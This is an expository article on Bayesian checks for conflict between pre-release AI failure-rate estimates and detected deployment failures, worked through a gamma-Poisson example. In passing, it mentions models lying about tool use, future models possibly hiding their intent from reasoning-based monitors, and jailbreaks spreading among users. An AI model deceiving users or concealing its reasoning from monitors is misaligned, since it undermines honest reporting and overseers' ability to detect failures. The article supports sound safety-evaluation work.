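# Prior-data conflict between pre-release AI risk estimates and deployment failure counts

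## How a failure estimate and a count of detected failures are compared

Prior-data conflict is a disagreement between what an analyst believed about a quantity before seeing any data and the values supported by the data. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst expresses the earlier belief as a probability distribution, called the prior, and revises it by a fixed rule when data arrive. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for prior-data conflict*, define it as the case where the prior puts most of its probability on values that are not feasible given the data.

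AI developers can run into this problem because they forecast failures before releasing a model and count failures afterwards. A company might state that its new model will do something seriously wrong once in a million sessions. Some months later, it has a list of failures that users, reviewers and automated monitors have found. If the list is longer than the forecast implied, the forecast may have been wrong, the company may have had bad luck, or its monitors may work better than it thought. To judge between these explanations, the company needs a statistical model of how failures occur and how they are detected.

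### What a developer states before release

A pre-release estimate is the failure rate a developer states before release, together with its uncertainty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI produces such estimates. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders (language models each instructed to look for one kind of misbehaviour) then checked the replies, and the share they flagged became the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use, and ran the same graders on real traffic after release.

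The arithmetic behind these forecasts is already Bayesian. When the graders flag K replies out of N, Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1), slightly different from the raw share K/N. This is the average of the distribution over the true rate that results from updating the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that carries very little information, on the K flagged replies. If the graders flag none of 100,000 replies, the forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000, where the raw share would be an implausible zero. The distribution is narrower relative to its average when K is larger. Williams and colleagues scored only the average against the later counts, but a developer who keeps the whole distribution can use it as a prior for the deployment data.

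That use of the estimate is sound only if the failure rate is the same in testing and deployment. Williams and colleagues caution that their forecasts hold for the mix of traffic they sampled, and that new tools, world events or the season can change that mix. A distribution based only on K and N accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the test conversations were unrepresentative of deployment, so it can be much too narrow.

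Serious failures are usually rare, which makes them hard to estimate this way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical floor at about 1 in 200,000 messages. To estimate rarer failures, a developer has to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore measure the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, since a query that looks harmless on one try may still fail once in several hundred. They put these probabilities on a transformed scale, fit a straight line through the ten highest, and extend the line to the number of queries the deployed model will receive. The forecast relies on the assumption that the line continues beyond the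 test data.

### Why the count after release is incomplete

A deployment record has two parts. Exposure, n, is the amount of use in which failures could occur, measured here as the number of sessions. The detected count, x, is the number of failures found. Failures can be missed at several stages between occurring and being counted.

Some sessions are never inspected. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users allowed them to be used for model improvement, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Graders also make mistakes on the sessions they do inspect. OpenAI adds that detecting some kinds of misbehaviour depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and that it may lose this ability if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. New kinds of failure are even harder to detect because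 no grader exists for them yet. In its search for new kinds of misalignment, the OpenAI team assumed perfect recall only for kinds that appeared at least ten times in its sample of about 700,000 items.

There is little settled practice to follow. The US standards agency NIST (2026) surveyed the monitoring of deployed AI systems through three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

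The detection rate, d, combines all these losses into the probability that a failure ends up on the list. If a developer can inspect half of all sessions and its graders catch 60% of the failures in that half, then d is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, assuming failures are equally common in the half it cannot inspect.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assumes that a failure labeller may both miss failures and flag successes as failures. When failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. A grader that wrongly flags one session in 100,000 will raise about 100 false alarms in 10 million sessions, which may contain ten true failures. The calculations below therefore take x to be the number of failures confirmed after someone has checked each alarm.

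A developer that runs one fixed grader before and after release, as OpenAI did, can compare the two flagged rates without knowing the detection rate d, as long as the grader works equally well on both sets of conversations. Both rates leave out failures that the grader cannot recognise. The developer needs d when the estimate is of the true failure rate, as it usually is for claims about serious harm.

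### From failures to detected failures

Let λ be the true failure rate, in failures per million sessions, and let n be the exposure in millions of sessions. If every session carries the same tiny chance of failure, independently of the others, the number of failures y follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly:

P(y) = e^(−λn) · (λn)^y / y!

The mean and variance of this distribution are both λn, so a deployment expected to produce 10 failures will often produce 7 or 13.

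Next comes detection. Suppose that each failure has the same probability d of landing on the list, independently of the rest. Given y failures, the detected count x is then binomial, like the number of heads in y tosses of a biased coin. The analyst does not know y, so the probability of x is a sum over every value of y that could lie behind it:

P(x) = Σ P(y) · [y! / (x!(y−x)!)] · d^x · (1−d)^(y−x), for all y ≥ x

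The sum simplifies to

P(x) = e^(−λnd) · (λnd)^x / x!

which is again a Poisson distribution, now with average λnd. Statisticians call this step thinning. The missed failures form a separate Poisson count with average λn(1−d), and the number of detected failures carries no information about them except through λ.

The same model applies to other counts of events that often go unreported. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, apply it to the assault figures that US colleges must publish. They stress that the reported counts depend only on the product of the true rate and the reporting probability, so many pairs of values fit equally well, a difficulty they trace to Moreno and Girón (1998). They used national crime survey data to distinguish between the pairs. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in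 Count Data* (2021) notes that even the extreme case of full reporting and a low true rate is always consistent with the counts. An AI developer therefore cannot tell from a list of failures how complete the list is. Evidence about d has to come from elsewhere, and d is treated as a known number here until uncertainty about it is discussed separately.

The estimate enters as a gamma distribution over λ, with density proportional to

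λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

Its average is a/b and its variance a/b². Reliability engineers have long paired this distribution with Poisson counts; *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (2026) adopts what it calls the well-known Poisson-Gamma framework for the failure rates of equipment. (That paper writes the distribution with a scale parameter, which is 1/b in the notation used here.) The attraction is convenience. As a function of λ, the Poisson probability of the detected count is proportional to λ^x · e^(−λnd), and multiplying it by the prior gives

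λ^(a+x−1) · e^(−(b+nd)λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a+x, b+nd). The update adds x to the shape a, which behaves like a number of failures already seen, and nd to the rate b, which behaves like an exposure already observed. Ten million sessions at a detection rate of 0.3 therefore count for as much as three million sessions in which the developer would have caught every failure.

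One more distribution is needed, for the counts that the developer should have expected. It comes from averaging the Poisson probability of x over all the values of λ that the prior allows, each with its own weight. The result is a negative binomial distribution:

P(x) = [Γ(a+x) / (Γ(a) · x!)] · [b/(b+nd)]^a · [nd/(b+nd)]^x

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The formula gives the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of detected counts that the prior, the exposure and the detection rate imply before anyone looks at the data. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the documentation of a widely used statistics program, describes such checks as a way to find out what data sets would be consistent with the prior. The negative binomial has the same mean as a Poisson count at the estimated rate, nd ·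 a/b, but a larger variance because the developer was unsure of the rate.

This comparison assumes that failures are independent, and there are reasons to doubt this for deployed AI models. Failures can come in bursts, for instance when a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) spreads among users. Eleven failures from one jailbreak are much weaker evidence about the general rate than eleven unrelated ones. The rate can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts during deployment complicate that comparison.

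The assumptions about detection may also fail. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) states the assumption that every occurrence has an equal chance of being reported, independently of the others. But a monitoring team that finds one failure will normally search for similar ones, so detections are clustered. The monitors may also be unable to detect a whole class of failures, in which case d is zero for that class even if the average is high. Bursts of failures and clustered detections both make the count more variable than the formulas allow, so a high count looks more surprising than it should.

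### The running example

A developer estimates before release that its model will fail seriously once per million sessions, and expresses this as a Gamma(4, 4) prior, which carries as much information as 4 failures in 4 million fully observed sessions. The estimate is fairly well supported by present standards, since the whole OpenAI study drew on about 1.3 million conversations. The prior has a mean of 1 failure per million sessions and a standard deviation of 0.5. It gives 95% probability to rates between 0.27 and 2.19 per million, and only about 4% to rates above 2.

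The model then runs for 10 million sessions, with d = 0.3. If the estimate is right, about 10 serious failures will occur, and the developer should expect to detect 3. The prior predictive distribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with 1.7 for a Poisson count with a known rate. It assigns a probability of 17% to exactly 3 detections and 0.35% to exactly 11. The probability of 11 detections is about 16 times what it would be if the developer had been certain of its estimate.

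Suppose first that the developer detects 3 failures, and then that it detects 11.

| | Before deployment | After 3 detections | After 11 detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of λ | Gamma(4, 4) | Gamma(7, 7) | Gamma(15, 7) |
| Average, per million sessions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 95% interval | 0.27 to 2.19 | 0.40 to 1.87 | 1.20 to 3.36 |
| Rate from the counts alone, x/(nd) | none | 1.00 | 3.67 |

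With 3 detections everything is in order. The counts agree with the estimate, the average stays where it was and the uncertainty shrinks.

With 11 detections the updated average is 15/7, or 2.14 per million, while the counts alone point to 3.67. The updated figure is a compromise, and the terms of the compromise were fixed before any failure occurred. The average after updating always equals

[b/(b+nd)] · (a/b) + [nd/(b+nd)] · (x/(nd))

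In the example, this gives a weight of 4/7 to the estimate and 3/7 to the counts. These weights do not depend on x, so if the developer had detected 30 failures, ten times the expected number, the estimate would still have had a weight of 4/7. The updated average would have been 4.86 per million, compared with 10 per million from the counts alone.

After 11 detections, the 95% interval runs from 1.20 to 3.36. The analyst ends up fairly confident in a range that excludes both the developer's original figure of 1 and the 3.67 implied by the counts. Worse, the result looks more certain than before, because the standard deviation has fallen from 50% to 26% of the mean. In this model, this ratio is always 1/√(a+x), so each additional failure lowers it, whether or not the failures fit the developer's estimate.

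A reader who saw only the final distribution also could not detect the conflict. If testing had found 9 failures in 4 million fully observed sessions, and deployment had then yielded 6 detections from the equivalent of 3 million, the rates would agree closely, at 2.25 and 2.00 per million, and the update would again end at Gamma(15, 7).

The difference changes the estimate of undetected failures. At 2.14 per million, about 15 serious failures would have gone undetected in the 10 million sessions, compared with about 26 at 3.67 per million.

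### What it means to overturn the estimate

Overturning the estimate means no longer relying on it. There are three different grounds for doing so, and a count can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

To check the estimate, the analyst compares the detected count with the prior predictive distribution and rejects the estimate if the count lies too far into the tails. This is usually judged by a conflict p-value, the prior predictive probability of a count at least as surprising as the one observed. The check requires no alternative theory, so a failed check does not show what is wrong. Evans and Moshonov distinguish a bad prior from a bad sampling model, which here would mean that failures or detections do not follow the Poisson formulas. Enough data will outweigh a bad prior, but a bad sampling model has to be changed. In the example, 100 million sessions would cut the estimate's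 weight from 57% to 12%, but waiting for that much data would mean accepting about 367 serious failures if the true rate is 3.67 per million.

A rival explanation can become more probable than the estimate, but only if someone names the rival and gives it a probability in advance. Suppose a sceptic had proposed a rate of 4 per million before release. At that rate, the probability of eleven detections is 11.4%, about 33 times their probability under the developer's prior. An observer who had given the sceptic a 5% chance of being right should now raise that to 63% and favour the sceptic's rate over the estimate. An observer who had started at 1% should raise it to 25% and still favour the estimate, even though the count is surprising.

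Finally, the updated rate can pass a limit set in advance. This comparison is mainly about whether the model is safe enough to keep running, rather than whether the original forecast was good. If the limit is 2 per million on the updated average, 11 detections are just enough to pass it, since 10 would give exactly 2. They fall well short of a limit of 3, and the updated distribution gives only a 7% probability to a rate that high. The updated average can also pass a limit when the forecast was good. If the developer had promised to act at anything above 1.2 per million, it would have to act after 5 detections, because the updated average would be 9/7, or 1.29, even though 5 detections where 3 were likely are no reason to doubt the estimate.

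## Checking the estimate before updating it

The update from Gamma(4, 4) to Gamma(15, 7) showed no sign of trouble, although 11 detections had a probability of only 0.35% under the developer's estimate. Some statisticians think the developer should not have made that update yet, because an analyst should first test a prior against the data and combine the two only if the prior passes. Under this approach, the developer rejects its estimate if the conflict p-value is at or below a cut-off chosen in advance, here 5% or 1%.

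### The case for testing first

The argument goes back to the statistician George Box. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he splits a Bayesian model into two factors:

P(λ, x) = P(x) · P(λ | x)

Box uses the factor P(λ | x), the posterior, for estimation. He uses the factor P(x), the prior predictive probability of the count, to look for faults in the model itself, which he calls criticism. Bayes' rule divides by P(x), so the posterior adds up to one whether P(x) was 17% or 0.35%. An analyst who looks only at the posterior therefore discards P(x), which measures how badly the estimate predicted the count.

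According to Box (1982), scientific work alternates between estimation and criticism. He thinks Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation and also helps compare models already proposed. But every posterior probability is conditional on the model, so criticism requires comparing the observed data with the data the model would generate in repeated sampling. Bailey and Box (1980) say in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that an analyst should draw conclusions from the posterior only after predictive checks have failed to discredit the model.

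The rule also has a practical reason. If the developer had replaced its estimate with the nearly uninformative Jeffreys prior, the updated average would have been 1.17 per million instead of 1.00 with 3 detections, and 3.83 instead of 2.14 with 11. The choice of prior therefore matters little with 3 detections but a great deal with 11. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) prove more generally, in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, that inferences based on how far the data raise or lower belief in each value are effectively robust to the prior when there is no prior-data conflict, but may not be when there is.

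A conflict between a pre-release estimate and the deployment data seems worth reporting, because the regulators and customers who rely on the updated rate never held the developer's beliefs. A committed Bayesian can object that a prior needs no test if it honestly records what the analyst believed, since updating is the proper response to surprise. Evans and Moshonov accept that an analyst may keep a prior after finding a conflict, but they point out that other people use the results and would want to know about it.

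### Why the sampling model comes first

Box compared the whole data set with its prior predictive distribution, so a poor match could come from a bad prior or a bad sampling model. Evans and Moshonov test the two separately. They start with the sampling model because if failures do not follow a Poisson distribution, whatever the rate λ, there is no true λ to compare the estimate with.

Evans and Moshonov use a minimal sufficient statistic to separate the test of the sampling model from the test for conflict with the prior. A statistic is sufficient if the rest of the data carry no further information about the parameter once its value is known, and minimal if no other sufficient statistic summarizes the data further. Here the full record lists which of the 10 million sessions produced a detected failure. When n and d are known, the total x is minimal sufficient. Given 11 detections, every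 way of distributing them over the sessions is equally likely, whatever the value of λ. Evans and Moshonov prove that the distribution of this remaining detail does not depend on the prior either. The arrangement of the failures can therefore reveal a fault in the sampling model, but only the total can conflict with the estimate.

To test the sampling model, the developer could divide its deployment into ten blocks of a million sessions. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that seven or more of the 11 detections fall in the same block is about 1 in 4,400. A developer that saw this should suspect a spreading jailbreak or a change to the system, and repair its sampling model before judging the estimate. The test would not reveal that the developer had assumed the wrong detection rate if the true rate was constant, because a different constant rate changes how many failures are detected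 but not how they are spread across the blocks. The error would then look like a conflict with the estimate.

*A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Jang, 2011) shows that Box's original check can fail completely as a test of the prior. Its example is a sample of normal measurements whose mean is unknown. Box's p-value depends on a sum of two terms. One is the scatter of the measurements around their average, which grows with the sample. The other reflects the distance between that average and the prior mean, and it stays bounded. In a large sample, the random variation in the scatter outweighs the second term, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the prior is good or bad.

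### How the conflict p-value ranks counts

Let m(x) be the prior predictive probability of x detections. Evans and Moshonov define the conflict p-value as

p = P( m(X) ≤ m(x) )

where X is a count drawn from the prior predictive distribution. In words, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all counts that were no more probable than the observed one. With d = 0.3, eight detections have a probability of 2.0% and zero detections 10.7%, so the sum includes only counts of eight or more and comes to 4.5%. With d = 1, the probability of 22 detections is 0.93% and that of zero is 0.67%. Zero now joins the sum and lifts it from 4.6% to 5.2%.

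Evans and Jang acknowledge that, for continuous measurements, the p-value from this ranking can change when the analyst expresses the same data on a different scale. Englert, Evans and colleagues (2018) note in *Checking the Model and the Prior for the Constrained Multinomial* that counts do not have this problem, because relabelling a count does not change its probability.

Evans and Jang also establish what the p-value measures when data are plentiful. As the sample grows, it converges to

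Π( π(λ) ≤ π(λ_true) )

where π is the prior density and Π the prior probability. The limit is the share of the prior that lies on rates with a density no higher than that of the true rate, so it shows how far out in the tails of the prior the truth lies. The theorem requires continuous data, but Evans and Jang found a way round this for counts with two categories, such as sessions with and without a detected failure. Englert and colleagues extended the result to any fixed number of categories.

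In the running example, the p-value settles below 0.05 as use accumulates if the true rate is above 1.99 per million or below 0.18. At a true rate of 3.67, it would settle near 0.0003. An estimate can be substantially wrong and still pass the check. If the true rate were 1.5, 50% above the developer's figure, the p-value would settle near 0.19, and no amount of further use would produce a lasting conflict.

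Vague estimates are especially hard to contradict. For Evans and Moshonov, a prior is noninformative only if it never conflicts with any data. Suppose the developer had stated Gamma(1, 1), with the same average of 1 per million but a 95% interval from 0.03 to 3.69. At d = 0.3, its upper-tail probability would first fall below 5% at 11 detections, compared with 8 for Gamma(4, 4) and 7 for a rate known exactly. A developer could therefore avoid contradiction by claiming to be very unsure, so passing the check counts in a developer's favor only if the estimate was narrow enough to fail.

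### Thresholds in the running example

A developer worried that the estimate understates risk will mostly care about high counts. The table therefore shows the prior predictive probability of at least the observed count (the upper tail) for 10 million sessions at three detection rates.

| | d = 1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected detections | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| First count at 5% or below | 22 (4.6%) | 8 (4.5%) | 4 (3.3%) |
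| First count at 1% or below | 29 (0.87%) | 11 (0.74%) | 6 (0.31%) |
| Rate implied by the 5% count, per million | 2.20 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Probability of 8 or more detections | 61% | 4.5% | 0.02% |
| Probability of 0 detections | 0.7% | 11% | 41% |
| Chance of reaching the 5% count if the true rate is 3.67 | over 99% | 86% | 50% |

Evans and Moshonov's ranking leaves the thresholds unchanged at d = 0.3 and d = 0.1. At d = 1 it raises the 5% threshold from 22 to 23, because the sum for 22 detections includes the probability of zero detections. The 1% threshold stays at 29 because 29 detections are less probable than zero, so the sum excludes zero.

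The developer expected ten serious failures, so eight detections are unremarkable if it catches every failure. If it catches three in ten, eight detections conflict with the estimate at the 5% level, and if it catches one in ten, they are close to impossible under the estimate. Readers therefore can't use a report of eight serious failures to judge the estimate without a stated detection rate.

Poor detection also weakens the check. At d = 0.1, the counts reach the threshold only if they imply a rate of at least 4 per million, and the check would miss a true rate of 3.67 per million half the time.

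Low counts can also conflict with the estimate. If a developer believes it catches every failure, the probability of finding none in 10 million sessions is 0.7% under the estimate. If that happens, its model may be much safer than forecast, or its monitors may be missing failures. At d = 0.3, the probability of finding none is 11%, and it would take about 15 million sessions without a detection to bring it down to 5%.

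### Divergences and prior expansions

A tail probability for one total is a crude check, and two later papers refine it. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) rank outcomes by how much they would change the analyst's beliefs, measured by a divergence between the prior and the posterior. This could be, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(posterior density/prior density) under the posterior. The p-value is the prior predictive probability of a divergence at least as large as the observed one.

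With d = 0.3, the divergence is 0.07 after 3 detections, which would hardly change the developer's mind, and 1.83 after 11. The p-values after 8 or 11 detections match those in the table, but the checks differ at the low end. Zero detections give a divergence of 0.52, between the values for 6 and 7 detections, so the p-value is 0.19. Ranking by probability gives 0.33, and an upper-tail check would never flag zero detections. With d = 1, the p-value for zero detections is 0.02 by divergence and 0.04 by probability.

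The large-sample limit explains the extra sensitivity. Nott and colleagues show that in this limit their p-value also measures how far the true value lies in the tails of the prior, but with the prior density divided by the Jeffreys prior. For a Poisson rate, this multiplies the density by √λ, which makes very low rates look more surprising. The analyst can compute the p-value from the posterior without first finding a sufficient statistic, which is convenient for complicated models.

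*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) lets the analyst choose what kind of conflict to look for. The analyst embeds the prior in a larger family with one extra parameter, γ. The check statistic is how fast the log-probability of the data rises as γ moves away from its original value. A steep rise means the data favour a change in that direction. If γ raises all the rates in the running example, the statistic increases with x, so the check reduces to the upper tail. If γ widens the prior around its average, the check tests for overconfidence.

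Overconfidence is easy to miss in a set of totals. For example, a developer might have independent Gamma(4, 4) estimates for 20 kinds of failure, each with an expected count of 3, and then detect no failures of ten kinds and six of each of the other ten. The total is 60, as forecast, and no single count looks alarming, since zero has a probability of 11% and six or more a probability of 13%. But the widening statistic, averaged over the 20 kinds, is almost four standard deviations above its expected value, because too many counts are far from the expected 3.

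The choice of direction affects how well the method works. In a regression problem, Nott and colleagues compared their check with an existing test for the same kind of departure. Their check did better in some cases with fewer coefficients than observations, and worse when coefficients outnumbered observations.

### Present practice

These checks are now available in ordinary software. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes a package for clinical trials, where regulators increasingly expect companies to justify their priors. The package reports a Box p-value, with a default cut-off of 0.05, and four other measures of conflict. Penn acknowledges that all five depend on the distance between the prior mean and the data relative to their spreads, so they are not independent evidence. One of them, the S-value, −log₂(p), expresses surprise in bits. For 11 detections at d = 0.3, it is 7.1 bits, about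 as surprising as seven heads in a row from a fair coin.

By default, *bayprior* treats both the prior and the data as normally distributed and computes

z = (rate from the data − prior mean) / √(prior variance + squared standard error)

This is a poor approximation for rare failures. With the usual standard error for a count, √x/(nd), 11 detections give a p-value of 0.028, compared with an exact upper-tail probability of 0.007. Eight detections give 0.12 instead of 0.045, and the approximate p-value does not reach the 5% cut-off until there are ten. The standard error grows with the count, so each extra failure also widens the allowance for error. At zero detections the standard error is zero and the formula gives 0.046, a false conflict. Developers should use Penn's exact option, which uses the negative binomial distribution when the prior is a gamma distribution and the data are counts.

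In Penn's synthetic cancer trial, 18 of 40 patients respond to treatment. The experts' pooled prior passes the check with a p-value of 0.50. A pessimistic prior centred on a 20% response rate fails with a p-value of 0.026, but this failure is harmless because the analyst included that prior as a stress test. Penn does not report how often the checks raise a false alarm when the prior is sound.

### Cut-offs, categories and alternatives

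The most obvious complaint is that the cut-off is arbitrary. Seven detections at d = 0.3 have an upper-tail probability of 7.9% and eight have 4.5%, yet the eighth failure is no more informative than the seventh. Evans and Moshonov advise analysts to plot the whole predictive distribution, and to separate statistical from practical significance by comparing the posterior with one based on a noninformative prior. If the two posteriors differ by too little to matter, the analyst can ignore the conflict. After 11 detections in 10 million sessions, the posteriors based on the pre-release estimate and the Jeffreys prior differ by 1.69 failures per million. After 110 detections in 100 million sessions, the p-value falls to 0.0005, but the difference also falls, to 0.33 failures per million.

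This reply works for the update but less well for the forecast. Nott and colleagues observe that a conflict remains informative even when the data far outweigh the prior, because it exposes a fault in how the prior was constructed. A developer that plans to use the same test method on its next model needs to know about that fault. Checking for it requires some cut-off, which is justified mainly because it fixes the rate of false alarms.

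That rate climbs quickly when a developer checks many kinds of failure. OpenAI forecast 20 kinds for GPT-5.4. If all 20 estimates were sound, the counts were independent and each case was like the running example, a threshold of eight detections would have a 60% chance of producing at least one false conflict. A threshold of 11 would cut this to 14%. To keep it below 5%, the developer could divide its cut-off by 20, which raises the threshold to 13 detections. But if the true rate were 3.67 per million, the chance of flagging a conflict would fall from 86% at a threshold of eight to 31% at 13. Checking repeatedly as the counts come in would produce more false conflicts.

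Evans (2007), in *Comment: Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, recommends that analysts choose a relevant set of checks before seeing the data and run only those, instead of hunting for defects. This prevents a developer or its critics from picking the worst of many results afterwards, but it does not restore the lost statistical power. A sensible compromise would be to reserve the looser threshold for the few kinds of failure that could do the most harm, provided the developer names them before release.

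Another objection is that a p-value doesn't specify an alternative. Eleven detections are improbable at 1 failure per million, but they are even more improbable at 0.5, so a low probability alone is no reason to prefer a particular alternative. Box would reply that criticism is most useful when nobody has yet thought of the right alternative. Prior expansions partly address this objection by specifying a direction, and mixture priors specify a full alternative and its probability.

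The result of the check also depends on how the analyst collected the data, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that evidence lies only in the likelihood. In an example from Evans and Moshonov, an analyst who places a uniform prior on a success probability and runs a fixed number of trials can never find a conflict. If the analyst instead runs trials until the k-th success and sees s failures along the way, the p-value is k/(s + k), which can be very small, although the posterior is the same. They explain that a success probability of zero is impossible under the second design, so a prior with weight near zero is no longer neutral. The upper-tail probability in the running example is the same whether the developer runs all 10 million sessions or stops at the eighth detection, because the eighth detection arrives within 10 million sessions exactly when those sessions contain at least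 eight detections.

### Using the data twice

Many statisticians distrust any procedure that fits a model to data and then judges it by the same data. Evans's more precise objection is that the analyst compares the fitted model with the same aspect of the data that the model depends on. The conflict p-value avoids this problem because the developer fixed the prior predictive distribution before the first failure came in.

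A popular alternative, the posterior predictive p-value, does have the problem. To calculate it, the analyst updates the prior, simulates new counts from the posterior and finds the share that are at least as large as the observed count. After 11 detections the posterior is Gamma(15, 7), which predicts an average of 6.4 detections in a repeat of the deployment. The probability of 11 or more is 9.8%, compared with 0.74% under the original estimate, because the update has already moved the prediction towards the observed count.

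An ordinary p-value for continuous data is uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so it falls below 5% in 5% of cases. Posterior predictive p-values instead cluster around ½, and more tightly as the data accumulate (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005, *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*). The paper mentions a case in which the value was 0.409 although the data clashed seriously with the model. In the running example, the posterior predictive p-value first falls below 5% at the fifteenth detection. Under the developer's estimate, 15 or more detections have a probability of 0.05%, so the test is about a hundred times stricter than its nominal 5% level.

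With more data, the posterior predictive check becomes even less likely to reveal the conflict. With 110 detections in 100 million sessions, its p-value rises to about 0.25, while the conflict p-value falls to 0.0005. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman does not regard the check's low power as a defect, since it reflects a feature of the data that the model fits almost automatically. That defence is fair when the analyst wants to examine some other feature, such as bursts of failures. But the updated model has been fitted to the total count, so a developer should not use the posterior predictive p-value as evidence that its original estimate was right.

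Hjort and colleagues propose correcting the posterior predictive p-value by simulating many data sets from the prior predictive distribution, computing the p-value for each, and reporting the share that are at least as small as the observed one. In the running example, the calibrated value for 11 detections is 0.74%. For a single total like this one, the calibrated value equals the upper-tail probability from Box's original check, because a larger count always gives a smaller posterior predictive p-value.

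The charge of double use is stronger when the developer changes its prior in response to a conflict. For Nott and colleagues, whether the change is justified depends on its cause. They imagine a prior based on an earlier experiment. A conflict prompts an investigation, which reveals that someone misreported the earlier data, and the analyst builds a new prior from the corrected figures. Few people would object. A developer could similarly revise its estimate after finding an error in its test set, but it could not use this justification if it merely widened the estimate until the conflict went away.

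When no error can be found, the analyst can use a method due to Evans and Jang. Before seeing any data, the analyst writes down a sequence of progressively weaker priors, then moves along it only as far as needed to avoid a conflict. The data still influence the choice of prior, but only through a rule that the analyst cannot adjust afterwards. Suppose the developer's sequence is Gamma(4, 4), Gamma(1, 1) and Gamma(0.5, 0.5), all with an average of 1 per million, and the developer uses a 5% cut-off on the upper tail. If there are 11 detections at d = 0.3, the probabilities of seeing at least that many under the three priors are 0.7%, 4.2% and 6.9%. The developer therefore uses the third prior, which gives an updated average of 3.29 per million instead of the 2.14 given by Gamma(4, 4).

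One drawback of a ladder is that the reported rate jumps at the cut-off. With 7 detections, the developer keeps its original prior and reports 1.57 per million. With 8, it moves up one rung and reports 2.25, although the original prior would have given 1.71. One more detected failure raises the reported rate by more than 40%, mostly because the developer has switched priors.

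## Heavy-tailed priors that yield to conflicting data

A developer can avoid the jumps of a ladder of priors by choosing, before release, a single prior whose influence fades smoothly as the counts move away from the estimate. Some Bayesians think such a prior makes a separate check unnecessary. In their view, 11 detections are surprising only because Gamma(4, 4) gave high rates almost no probability, so the developer should have expressed its uncertainty better in the prior.

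### The case for updating without a check

The British statistician Dennis Lindley defended this position for decades. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, calls a set of probabilities coherent if they obey the rules of probability. To be coherent, a geneticist who gives a plant a 0.4 chance of being red and a 0.2 chance of being pink must give it a 0.6 chance of being red or pink. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, explains that if a bookmaker's odds break these rules, a customer can combine bets to guarantee a profit.

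By the same rules, a developer that states a prior for λ and a Poisson model for the counts has already fixed its conclusion for every possible count, including 11. If it discards the prior after 11 detections, it abandons that conclusion.

Lindley's 1980 paper was partly a reply to Box, whose predictive check he considered incoherent. The p-value for 11 detections includes the probabilities of 12, 13 and every higher count, although the developer saw none of these. Lindley also denied that a low probability is enough to discredit a model. He imagined a scientist who models a string of zeros and ones as independent random draws. Under this model, a perfectly alternating string is as improbable as one with ones at exactly the prime-numbered places. The scientist can think of a plausible mechanism for the alternating string and should investigate it. No plausible mechanism comes to mind for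 the prime-numbered pattern, so the scientist can only conclude that something unusual has happened. In 2000 Lindley compared people who reject a model without having a better one to people who refuse to vote because they dislike every candidate.

Bayesians guard against overconfidence by stating their doubt in advance. Lindley described a scientist who is certain that a sequence behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next toss an even chance of being a one, and is coherent in doing so. Lindley therefore proposed also requiring that no logically possible value have a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong.

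For a continuous quantity such as λ, the rule requires a density above zero everywhere. Gamma(4, 4) meets this requirement but gives rates above 3.67 per million a probability of only about 1 in 3,600. Cromwell's rule is therefore too weak for the developer, who also has to leave enough probability at high rates for a realistic number of failures to make them credible. An example in Lindley's 2000 paper suggests one way to do this. In it, outliers lead an analyst to replace a normal distribution with Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails that includes the normal as a limiting case.

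### Which source prevails

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) traces the use of heavy-tailed distributions to handle conflicting information to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. Lindley first analyzed the idea in 1968, and Dawid (1973), Hill (1974) and O'Hagan (1979) developed a formal theory, now known as the theory of conflict resolution.

Suppose a prior centred on 0 is combined with a single measurement of 10. If both distributions are normal with a variance of 1, the updated average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the analyst becomes confident in values that neither source supports. If the prior is instead a Cauchy distribution, whose density far from the centre falls only with the square of the distance, the updated average is about 9.8. If the prior is normal and the measurement error is Cauchy, the average is about 0.2. In both Cauchy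 cases, the source with the lighter tail prevails because a light tail makes a large error in that source almost impossible, while a heavy tail allows for one.

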